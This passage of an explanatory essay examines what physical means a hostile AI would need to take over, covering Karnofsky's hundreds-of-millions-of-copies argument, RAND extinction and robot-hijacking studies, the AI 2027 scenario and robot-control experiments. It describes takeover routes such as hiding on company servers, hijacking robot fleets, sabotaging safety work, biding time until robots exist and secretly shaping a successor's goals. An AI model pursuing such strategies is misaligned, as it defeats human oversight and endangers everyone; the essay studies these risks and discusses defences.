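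Perhaps most of the people helping a hostile AI wouldn't need to know about its plan. One reader of Understanding AI pointed out that Amazon warehouse staff already pick and pack whatever items the software lists, so a hostile AI that controlled the software could send goods anywhere. Another noted that anyone can earn money from a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. Lee welcomed the warehouse example but couldn't see how an AI would get from that to ruling the world.

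These examples suggest that an AI could use unwitting people for jobs that look ordinary on their own, such as renting an office or assembling a machine. It would have more trouble getting them to do work whose purpose is obvious, such as preparing to fight an army. An AI that starts with a few online accounts could therefore use human intermediaries to get money and some machines, but still lack the means to hold power against open resistance.

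Lee's other main objection is that the AI would need people to keep it running. Data centres, power lines and fibre-optic cables break all the time, and if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working. In 2023 few if any robots could do that repair work, and the robots needed people to repair them too. Lee concluded that any AI takeover would happen gradually over several decades. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could quickly do without humanity, but, as Cotra noted, AI could rule while people still did key physical work. Those people could refuse, so the AI would need some way to make them cooperate, which would be harder the more of them there were.

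### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. The AI he describes has no body but can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Its advantage is the number of copies its developer could afford to run, a point Ngo also made.

He took his figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for an AI built around 2036. Training the AI takes 10^30 elementary calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computation that went into training could keep this many copies going for a year:

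10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

That is roughly 320 million copies, or about 6% of the world's working-age population. The computers used for training could run all of them at once if training had taken exactly a year, or over a billion if it had taken three months, since the computers would then have to be four times as fast.

Both inputs are very uncertain. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, there would be about 3 million copies, which is still more than the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. A reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent nearly all its money on training and couldn't afford to run the result. Karnofsky replied that investors who had backed a speculative project would probably put in the same amount again once it worked, and that computing would keep getting cheaper.

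The copies could then earn money as software engineers, scientists or traders and spend it on more computers. They could also research how to run AI more efficiently, so that more copies fit on the same machines. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can use only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about such a population, and that AI's lack of a body is no more reassuring.

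But he doesn't think software alone would be enough. If everybody realised what the copies were doing, people could attack or shut down the places that housed most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could run servers and factories without anyone switching them off. Human allies might buy or rent it for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. From there they could expand, and eventually they would need their own military equipment or control over other people's.

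Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would stop the process in time. Rebels often behave until they see a real chance of winning, and then a civil war can start quickly. One reader replied that civil wars involve many competing interests, whereas nearly everyone would have reason to unite against an AI takeover. The reader admitted, however, that humanity's record of cooperating on global problems is far from perfect.

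Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would work together. Copies of a single model seem likely to have similar goals, at least at first. Models from different companies might not, and even a small difference could divide them. Karnofsky thinks there is a reasonable chance that AIs would have a lot in common, since companies would probably train them similarly, but he leaves the question open.

### What the copies would still have to get from other people

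Lee replied to Karnofsky in a comment on Understanding AI that AIs with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would still have to build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. A factory on a remote island would first need a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a world war.

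This is a strong objection to the claim that an AI could take over starting with only money. It is weaker if people have already put AI in charge of factories and military equipment. Lee agrees that this would be dangerous, so he wants people to keep control of weapons and key infrastructure. Karnofsky thinks that companies will by default spread AIs throughout the economy because doing so is profitable, perhaps giving them direct control of many robots and weapons.

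The economist Robin Hanson had raised a more general objection in 2008, in an online debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should find it more plausible when the company is a small team of AIs.

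Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team gave a famous demonstration of video conferencing, an early form of hypertext, and the first computer mouse the public had seen. A few years later the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson didn't think the team had missed some crucial idea, but tools also need thousands of small improvements. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, and no small group can supply them all.

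In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) had already argued that people who think about the future expect too much self-sufficiency. Humans became rich through a worldwide division of labour, and he doubted that anyone would give it up soon. When he returned to the essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, during the debate with Yudkowsky, he conceded that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that connected groups were improving too and remained far ahead.

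Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He believed AI would be an innovation on the scale of human brains, which had already produced one takeover of the world. He cared most about how quickly an AI's output could feed back into improving the AI. Engelbart could build better software, but he couldn't use it to build a better version of himself. A commenter on Hanson's blog suggested that the danger came less from isolated groups than from companies like Google, which take ideas from the rest of the world and keep many of their own improvements private.

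Karnofsky's numbers weaken the Engelbart comparison further, because 320 million workers are not a small team and might make many of the thousands of small improvements themselves. One of Hanson's predictions also looks doubtful now. He expected software in general to become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for human in conversation, and developers have instead built general-purpose models that do much more than chat. But the copies would still need chips, electricity and machines from the rest of the economy, which can't be produced by writing alone.

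Hanson's argument can therefore also be a reason to take an AI's access more seriously. If wealth and technology come from exchange with millions of other people, then an AI with bank accounts, suppliers and customers is much better placed than one in a sealed room. But it also depends on suppliers who can refuse to deal with it, and it would have to compete with other AIs. A reader of Understanding AI expected that businesses with similar AI would already have taken most of the easy ways to make money, which would slow a rogue system's first steps even if it worked very hard.

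### How much the starting setting matters

If the strong form is right, it makes little difference whether an AI starts in a box or with broad access. A superintelligence would talk or hack its way out, perhaps within days, and then get whatever else it needed. Developers who kept it offline would gain very little time, and their safety would depend almost entirely on the AI's goals. Someone who believes this has good reason to put more effort into making AI trustworthy, or into not building it, than into deciding which accounts to give it.

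In the argument from numbers, the speed of a takeover can depend heavily on the AIs' starting position. Where AIs already run much of the economy, they have money and servers, perhaps robots too, and mainly have to coordinate and find somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. One of them would have to break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit some people and earn money to expand. It would therefore take longer to acquire its missing reach, which lengthens that part of the timing inequality given earlier.

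Karnofsky thinks the cautious world could be more dangerous in many ways, because an escaped AI would find a great deal of unused computing power and few rivals competing for it. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Limiting how many AIs people use could therefore slow an escaped AI at first but leave it more room to grow later. Whether that makes a rapid takeover less likely depends on whether anyone notices the AI during the slow early period, when it might look like a few people renting servers for a trading business.

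The argument from numbers would apply to the first human-level AI, which by definition isn't superintelligent. But a laboratory could keep thousands of copies in a box and set them to work on AI research, and they could become superintelligent there. The strong form would then apply to a system that had started with almost no access to the outside world. Even so, it would have to wait for people to build and test things until it had machines that could do the work.

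## Scenario studies of what a takeover would need in the physical world

Several groups have written step-by-step scenarios to work out how much machinery a hostile AI would need. The writers have to decide who would move supplies and keep the power on, which can reveal requirements missing from a general argument. The scenarios can't give a reliable probability, because every added detail makes the whole story less likely.

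### Three ways to kill everyone

The most sceptical study is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In it, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team doubted the value of forecasters' estimates of the risk. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because survivors might rebuild.

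The team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widespread.

Pandemics were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of about 8.2 billion people would still leave some 820,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, the AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

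Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team accepted that this was a true extinction threat and might refute their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run a huge chemical industry and hide its purpose from the rest of the world.

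According to Vermeer, an AI could cause extinction only if it met four conditions. It would need extinction as a goal, control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. Running without maintainers is a particular problem in a pandemic. The AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to spread the disease. If it used people, the pandemic would kill them too, and the RAND team thought the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down. The AI might then stop working before it reached the last survivors.

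Although one convincing scenario would refute the RAND hypothesis, finding three scenarios unconvincing can't confirm it, because an AI might choose a fourth method or combine several, as the report says a capable adversary might. The list of requirements is more useful than the verdicts because it applies to many plans the team didn't examine.

### Why ruling takes less than killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied that RAND was wrong to use killing everyone as the threshold, because those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about one in 7,800. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. For instance, it could build its robots first, and it would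 no longer have to hide its chemical plants.

This is a good objection to treating RAND's result as reassurance about takeover. One reader defended the report by arguing that RAND had deliberately studied only ways of causing extinction and had never offered reassurance about anything else. The Dutch example also shows that a threat needs force to back it up. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and could have bombed more cities. The occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting, so it wouldn't count as lasting control. An AI trying to rule by threats would need forces in many countries that people couldn't easily remove.

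To kill everyone, an AI would have to reach people on every remote island and in every bunker, and to keep operating afterwards it would also have to run its own power stations. An AI that took over without killing everyone could leave the power stations to people, as Cotra noted, but it would have to control governments, armies and other important institutions.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. They discuss a halfway stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI tells them to. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take more like tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered across the world. If a factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the last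 1% of the work. He also thinks much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a clever enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to operate without people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. But Lee agrees that an AI could run a society of willing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't tolerate it.

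### A fleet with one weak point

Robots already in use could help an AI gain physical power faster. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a second RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if human-level AI arrived when millions of capable robots were already in homes, streets and workplaces. They reason from what robots could do and how attackers behave, without testing any robots or estimating how likely an attack is.

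Vermeer and colleagues worry mainly that many robots may have the same vulnerability. Robots of one make usually run similar software and get updates from the same company, so one flaw could expose all of them to attack. They warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control. They compare a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee, who is already inside the building.

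When robots share software, a single flaw could expose all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any given robot, and there are a million robots. If they all run different software and their chances are independent, the attacker will end up with about 10,000. If they all share the same flaw, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting all of them and a 99% chance of getting none. The average is the same, but only the shared software makes it possible to capture the entire fleet, which could take an AI from having no robots to having a great many within a day.

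Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harms by who is responsible:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Threats to leaders and their families | Continuing campaign | Insurgency using robots | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Threats to opponents | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
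| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

AI doesn't have its own row in the paper's table, but the paper says a misaligned AI might do the same things as a hostile state. Its main example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which some hijacked machines damage the area's fuel supplies while others block roads and railways. The attack would endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had replaced many of the workers who used to do them.

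Such an attack would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't put anyone in charge of the United States. People would presumably disconnect every robot they could find. To turn a hijacking into a takeover, an AI would have to keep the robots charged and repaired while people tried to switch them off.

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the defences in a pyramid. The base is safe design, such as robots that move out of the way when they malfunction. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is laws and incentives, including liability for manufacturers, mandatory standards and bans. The researchers suggest, for example, that robots should accept software updates only when plugged into an authorised charging station, which would make it harder to hijack a whole fleet at once. They also suggest giving each robot only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires,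 since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

Some of these suggestions create new problems. One would ban human-level AI from robots' control systems and use narrower software instead, but would let human-level AI write that software. An untrustworthy AI might hide something in it. Another would ban most wireless reception but require receivers for emergency shutdown and keep-away signals, and every receiver is another possible way in.

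The larger difficulty is economic, because a robot that can walk anywhere and handle anything is valuable to its owner for the same reasons it is valuable to a hijacker. Vermeer and colleagues conclude that few restrictions, if any, would reduce the danger everywhere without hurting the economy, so they want most limits to depend on the setting. A cleaning robot might be fine in an office but not in a military command centre. They would still ban armed, generally capable robots from all civilian use, and they want governments to start soon, while designs are cheap to change. Manufacturers could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would have trouble checking millions of machines.

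### Ordinary robots instead of nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario gives an AI physical power through molecular nanotechnology, which many people think is impossible or very far away. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five advantages nanotechnology gives the AI in that scenario and examines whether anything else could provide them: it is easy to hide, quick to build, able to kill everyone at once, independent of human workers, and a source of much greater computing power. Ordinary robots could also make the AI independent of human workers, but people would see the factories and might attack them before they were finished.

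The author then describes a world where nanotechnology doesn't work and AI never becomes vastly superhuman. The AI first gains power in one country with human help, perhaps as the secret adviser to an elected leader. It then uses that country to build robots that can build more robots, and finally attacks the rest of the world. The author thinks that the building stage might take about a year, that chip factories would be the main difficulty, and that the AI would be most vulnerable during this stage.

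One of Lee's objections to a takeover by remote workers was that local officials would ask what a large factory was for. Controlling a government would help with this, because a government can approve its own factories and keep them secret from its citizens. Hiding them from other governments would be much harder. The author says the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, but gives no calculation showing that a single country could do this in a year. Other AIs might also use that time to take over other countries.

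The post is more persuasive about why an AI would need robots. Without them, an AI could still kill everyone and itself, or rule by forcing people to work for it. It would need a self-sustaining robotic infrastructure only if it wanted to go on without people. In the post's example, a world where every household already owned a robot would offer most of nanotechnology's advantages. Nobody would need to hide the robot factories, because people would have wanted the robots.

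### Robots that people build for the AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, removes the need for secrecy. In its more pessimistic ending, people build a robot economy because an AI advises them to, and the AI turns on them once it is built.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote most of the scenario over more than a year, with help from Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they tried to predict the most likely course of major developments, such as when AI would become superhuman, and then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave the AI a particular set of goals, which Lifland recalls giving only a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They also didn't choose the most likely event at every step, because that would have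 made the story too normal. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67% (1 − 0.97^36).

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. Its AI develops its own goals and secretly sabotages the company's safety work. Staff notice warning signs, but a committee of company and government officials votes to continue because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. By the end of the year the AI is superintelligent, and it soon advises most of the influential people in Washington. In 2028 the United States and China set up special zones where AI can direct industry with few restrictions. Human workers build the first robot factories under the AI's instructions, and the robots then build more factories.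 In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone, and the robots keep its computers running.

The AI never tries to escape from the company, although many earlier writers expected a misaligned AI to do so as soon as it could. Lifland gives several reasons. An escaped AI would probably fall behind the AIs that stayed inside the leading companies, because those companies own most of the best computers. The more widely it spread, the more likely somebody would be to notice. If it stayed and seemed trustworthy, the company would hand it more and more decisions, and the government would follow.

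The choice between acting and waiting can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, q its chance if it acts later with more access, and s the chance that nobody discovers or replaces it in the meantime. If it cares only about eventual success, it should wait when

s × q > p

In an example with invented numbers, an AI with no robots has a 30% chance of taking over successfully now, and would have a 95% chance after people had built it a robot economy. If it has an 80% chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 76% chance of success, so its better option is to wait. If inspections and frequent replacement cut its chance of lasting to 25%, waiting gives it only about a 24% chance, so its better option is to act at once. People would then face an earlier but much weaker attempt.

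Expecting to receive robots raises q, which gives even a hostile AI a reason to behave well until people have built them. Waiting also changes the earlier calculation of how long a takeover takes, because if people give the AI the physical access it lacks, it may have everything it needs before it does anything that looks like a takeover attempt.

The argument depends on the AI surviving its replacement. Companies regularly retire old models, and a new one might have different goals. OpenBrain's AI solves this by secretly giving its successor the aim of protecting it. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why an AI should find that easy when humans find it so hard to control an AI's goals. Lifland answered that the AI would put at least a thousand times as much effort into the problem as human researchers could, adjusted for quality. He added that passing on existing goals might be easier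 than instilling new ones. But he thinks an AI that couldn't control its successor's goals would have the strongest case for escaping early, since it would lose either way.

Once the AI in the story is confident that people can't take back control, it has little reason to hurry. Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the killing starts. He says the writers had no strong view on the exact length of the delay, but that the AI wanted to be extremely sure it could survive alone. Although the robots take years to build, this is a rapid takeover by the definition used here, because people lose control before they respond effectively. The AI gains control mainly by advising people, and needs the robots only so that it can survive without people.

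### What the authors of *AI 2027* have changed

When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks was 2028. By the time of the interview it was about 2030, and Lifland's was about 2035. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved the dates slightly earlier. It estimates that AI has been progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. At 75% of that speed, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027. The group now expects a somewhat slower takeoff than its previous model predicted, because it now allows for the time needed to retrain an AI after each improvement in method. It also counts one prediction for mid-2026 as wrong, since China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into a national effort.

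These revisions mostly concern how quickly AI becomes clever. They don't test the robot build-up, which the scenario places in 2028 and 2029.

Lifland also told AXRP that he now expects several companies to be close together, whereas the scenario has one clear leader. This weakens the case for waiting, because an AI that captured its own company might win over only part of the government. It also makes escape less attractive, because other companies could use their AIs to look for rogue systems. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at below 50%, because it would have to give up very little to keep people alive. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

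The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (July 2026). In the story, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The American and Chinese governments agree to limit both robot production and AI progress. Even so, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan would therefore still result in a lot of machinery for an AI to use, but it would give people about ten more years to make the AI trustworthy first.

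### Which physical capacities are indispensable

The studies seem to disagree about how much an AI needs, but they are mostly asking about different outcomes.

| Study | Outcome | Physical capacity it treats as indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's extinction study | Everyone dies | Control of key physical systems, and survival without human maintainers |
| Vermeer and colleagues | Large-scale attack | Many capable robots that an attacker can control together |
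| *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* | AI replaces people | Robots that can build robots, chips and power supplies |
| *AI 2027* | AI takes control, then kills nearly everyone | Computers and access to decision-makers for control; a self-sufficient robot economy before the killing |

None of these studies shows that an AI needs robots to take control. The RAND extinction study, the LessWrong post and *AI 2027* all treat independence from human labour as necessary for an AI that means to outlive humanity. This agreement is useful but not very surprising, since computers need electricity and someone or something has to supply it. The studies provide much less evidence about whether people would keep obeying an AI that still needed them, which matters more for takeover.

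They also differ on whether the robots or the AI come first. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, robots are already widespread when human-level AI arrives, so an AI could take control of them in a day by exploiting one flaw. In *AI 2027*, the first human-level AI has plenty of computers but few robots, and has to wait for people to build more. That delay gives people a chance to stop, but in the story they order the robots themselves.

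## Experiments in which general-purpose models control robots

An AI that gained access to existing robots would still need to be able to operate them. Until recently this was a serious obstacle, because engineers typically wrote special code for each task or trained a model on data from the particular robot. An AI would have had to do the same before it could use an unfamiliar robot. Since 2025, several groups have connected general-purpose models to robots to find out how much of this work the models can do alone.

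### Two ways to drive a robot

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Google announced the first one, RT-2, in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains how it worked. Google began with PaLM-E, a language model that could also interpret pictures. Engineers sent it an image from the robot's camera and asked, for example, how the robot should move a can of Coke to Taylor Swift, whose photograph stood on the counter. The model output a string of numbers specifying where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model produced more numbers. A simple task could take dozens of rounds.

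RT-2, a Google model that controls robots, correctly moved a can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. She had never appeared in the robot training data, but the model had learned about her from the web. It learned to move an arm from data that Google collected by having people steer 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. Most robot models since then have used the same basic design. According to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), they remain limited by the machines and tasks in their training data and often do badly at tasks they haven't seen.

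The alternative is to use a general-purpose model without robot-specific training. The model processes camera images, writes code to move the robot, checks the result and corrects its mistakes. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to break jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to carry out each step. Newer models can control much more of the movement themselves. *VICTR* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot. Astra first wrote a program that connected to the robot, sent it target positions 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. The researchers then froze that program. During each attempt, Astra examined the camera images, planned one to three seconds of movement, sent the plan to the program and then examined new images.

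This method matters more for takeover because it can work without the months of data collection. A model can try to use any robot that accepts commands from a computer program, even if neither the robot's maker nor the model's developer intended it. An AI that can reach the robot's programming interface already has robotic access, and is limited mainly by its skill and the owner's security.

### Getting a strange machine to work

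Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested the first step in controlling an unfamiliar robot, which is getting it to respond at all. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them experts in robotics, tried to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams and let only one use Claude. That team did more of the tasks and took about half as long. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 try the tasks without people, it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Butter-Bench* (2025) tested the high-level decisions a household robot has to make. The best language models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%.

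In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks ten months later with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. The times for Opus 4.7 are averages over three trials.

| | Four tasks both teams finished | Five tasks the team with Claude finished |
|---|---|---|
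| People without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the faster human team. It wrote a tenth as much code as that team, and much of it worked the first time. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general progress in the models, so a developer could make an AI better at using robots without meaning to.

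These tasks were mostly software work, such as reading the robot's camera and laser sensor, writing a control program and recognising a beach ball. The result shows that a model can complete the setup stage in minutes, at least on a popular commercial robot with published software. It isn't evidence of physical skill, because language models were already good at this kind of software work.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It walked the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards the start, but with too little control to bring it back. The human teams had also failed to program this, although with some practice they could gently nudge the ball back using a hand-held controller. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very probably do the same with more time and better supporting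 software. They didn't test harder engineering, such as writing the low-level controls that keep the robot standing.

### How much depends on the controls

A month later, in *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied how models controlled robots. At one extreme, a model set the force of each motor. At the other, it gave simple steering commands to a robot whose own software handled balance. In between, it could write a control program or train a new controller by trial and error.

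The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. In simulation, no model ever got a collapsed Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to stand back up. In a simulated kitchen, where a typical task was to put a plate on the stove with a robot arm, the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks and several completed none.

Small aids improved the models' performance substantially. The researchers gave the models a cursor they could place on the camera image to identify an object and learn its distance. The cursor raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. A compass showing which way the robot faced helped every model with navigation, and helped more than most of the extra views of the scene that the researchers tried. The models seem to have struggled mainly with keeping track of where things were.

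Berman and colleagues also paired each model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that suggested movements for it to accept, change or replace. Every general-purpose model then did far better than it had alone, but worse than MolmoAct did without supervision, because the general-purpose models kept overriding good suggestions. Supervision was most useful on tasks outside MolmoAct's training. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, some of the stronger models did better, and Mythos Preview succeeded at a significant share.

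The models were less successful at controlling a real robot dog, and none completed a lap of the office corridors by sight. One model's reasoning placed a small bin safely off to the left, but the robot walked into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and made the robot charge at the door until someone stopped it.

Berman and colleagues conclude that safety tests should treat a model's access as part of the system being tested. Testing the model alone will understate what it can do once connected to a competent controller, which most commercial four-legged robots already have. Because a robot maker might add a controller after testing, it is harder to predict what an AI will be able to do from its own test scores.

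### GPT-6 Astra against specialised robot models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and people soon began connecting it to robots. In one popular demonstration, an OpenAI employee gave Astra a robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the arm cost about $150. Astra's fifth attempt at a painting was astonishingly good, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In another demonstration, researchers showed Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and it got a robot arm to do the same on the first try.

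Such videos show what a model can do at its best. Huxiu also reports a simple repeated test, in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can land anywhere in the bowl, while the puzzle piece needs careful alignment and the right amount of force.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. Galbot, a Chinese robotics company, tested Astra mostly in simulation, both alone and with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. In the combined system, π0.5 proposed movements, and Astra accepted or corrected them.

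| Test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: one arm, mainly picking up and placing objects (success) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| RoboDojo: two arms, including packing, building and folding (success) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with robot hands (score out of 100, with credit for partial progress) | 17 | 44 | 62 |

Differences in test conditions affect the comparison. Nobody had trained π0.5 on the RoboLab tasks, so that test measured how well each system handled something new, and Astra won easily. π0.5 had been trained on the RoboDojo tasks, but its 16% score comes from published results rather than a matched run. The Galbot Team also deliberately chose mostly tasks that π0.5 had done badly on, to leave room for improvement, so the score understates its usual performance on RoboDojo. For the tests with robot hands, the team trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations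 of each task, and it scored well above Astra alone.

Astra alone scored 100 at sorting objects into categories, compared with about 25 for π0.5, but only 36 at putting bottles in a bin, compared with about 80 for π0.5. When they worked together on RoboDojo, Astra supplied or corrected only 14% of the movement steps. It might change which object the arm was reaching for, or detect that the task was unfinished, and leave the rest to π0.5. Astra had the most trouble controlling fingers, which could push the object away if they all closed at once. In one case, it reported success while an egg that should have been upright lay on its side.

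Astra was better at navigation. In simulated buildings, it followed route instructions to the end 92% of the time and found a named object 82% of the time, though with long detours. But it failed all five attempts to get a simulated humanoid over an obstacle course when it had to supply detailed reference movements for the body.

Other tests gave broadly similar results. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest reported in Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised model called Paimon at complicated physical jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one case a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once someone told it to hold the handles. By contrast, *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action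 Models* (2026) reports that Astra outperformed robot models that use touch sensors as well as cameras.

Toropov (2026) found a similar difference on a real robot between writing code in advance and reacting to camera images. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a report from the data company Toloka, describes a two-armed robot that had to pick one of three objects and put it in the correct container. When Astra wrote a control program beforehand, the robot succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes. When Astra watched the cameras and chose the movements as it went, the robot succeeded in 90%. The program failed mainly on unforeseen cases, such as oddly shaped clamps. An AI controlling an unfamiliar robot would meet many such cases, so the ability to watch and react would probably be more useful to it than the ability to write a good program in advance.

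### A humanoid doing household jobs

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested models on real robot arms in its own laboratory in October 2026 and on a simulated humanoid in November. In the humanoid study, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, then kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting from those notes each time.

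This design measures something close to learning to operate a new machine while using it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including credit for partial progress, compared with 57.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 53.7 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and Sol in 41.

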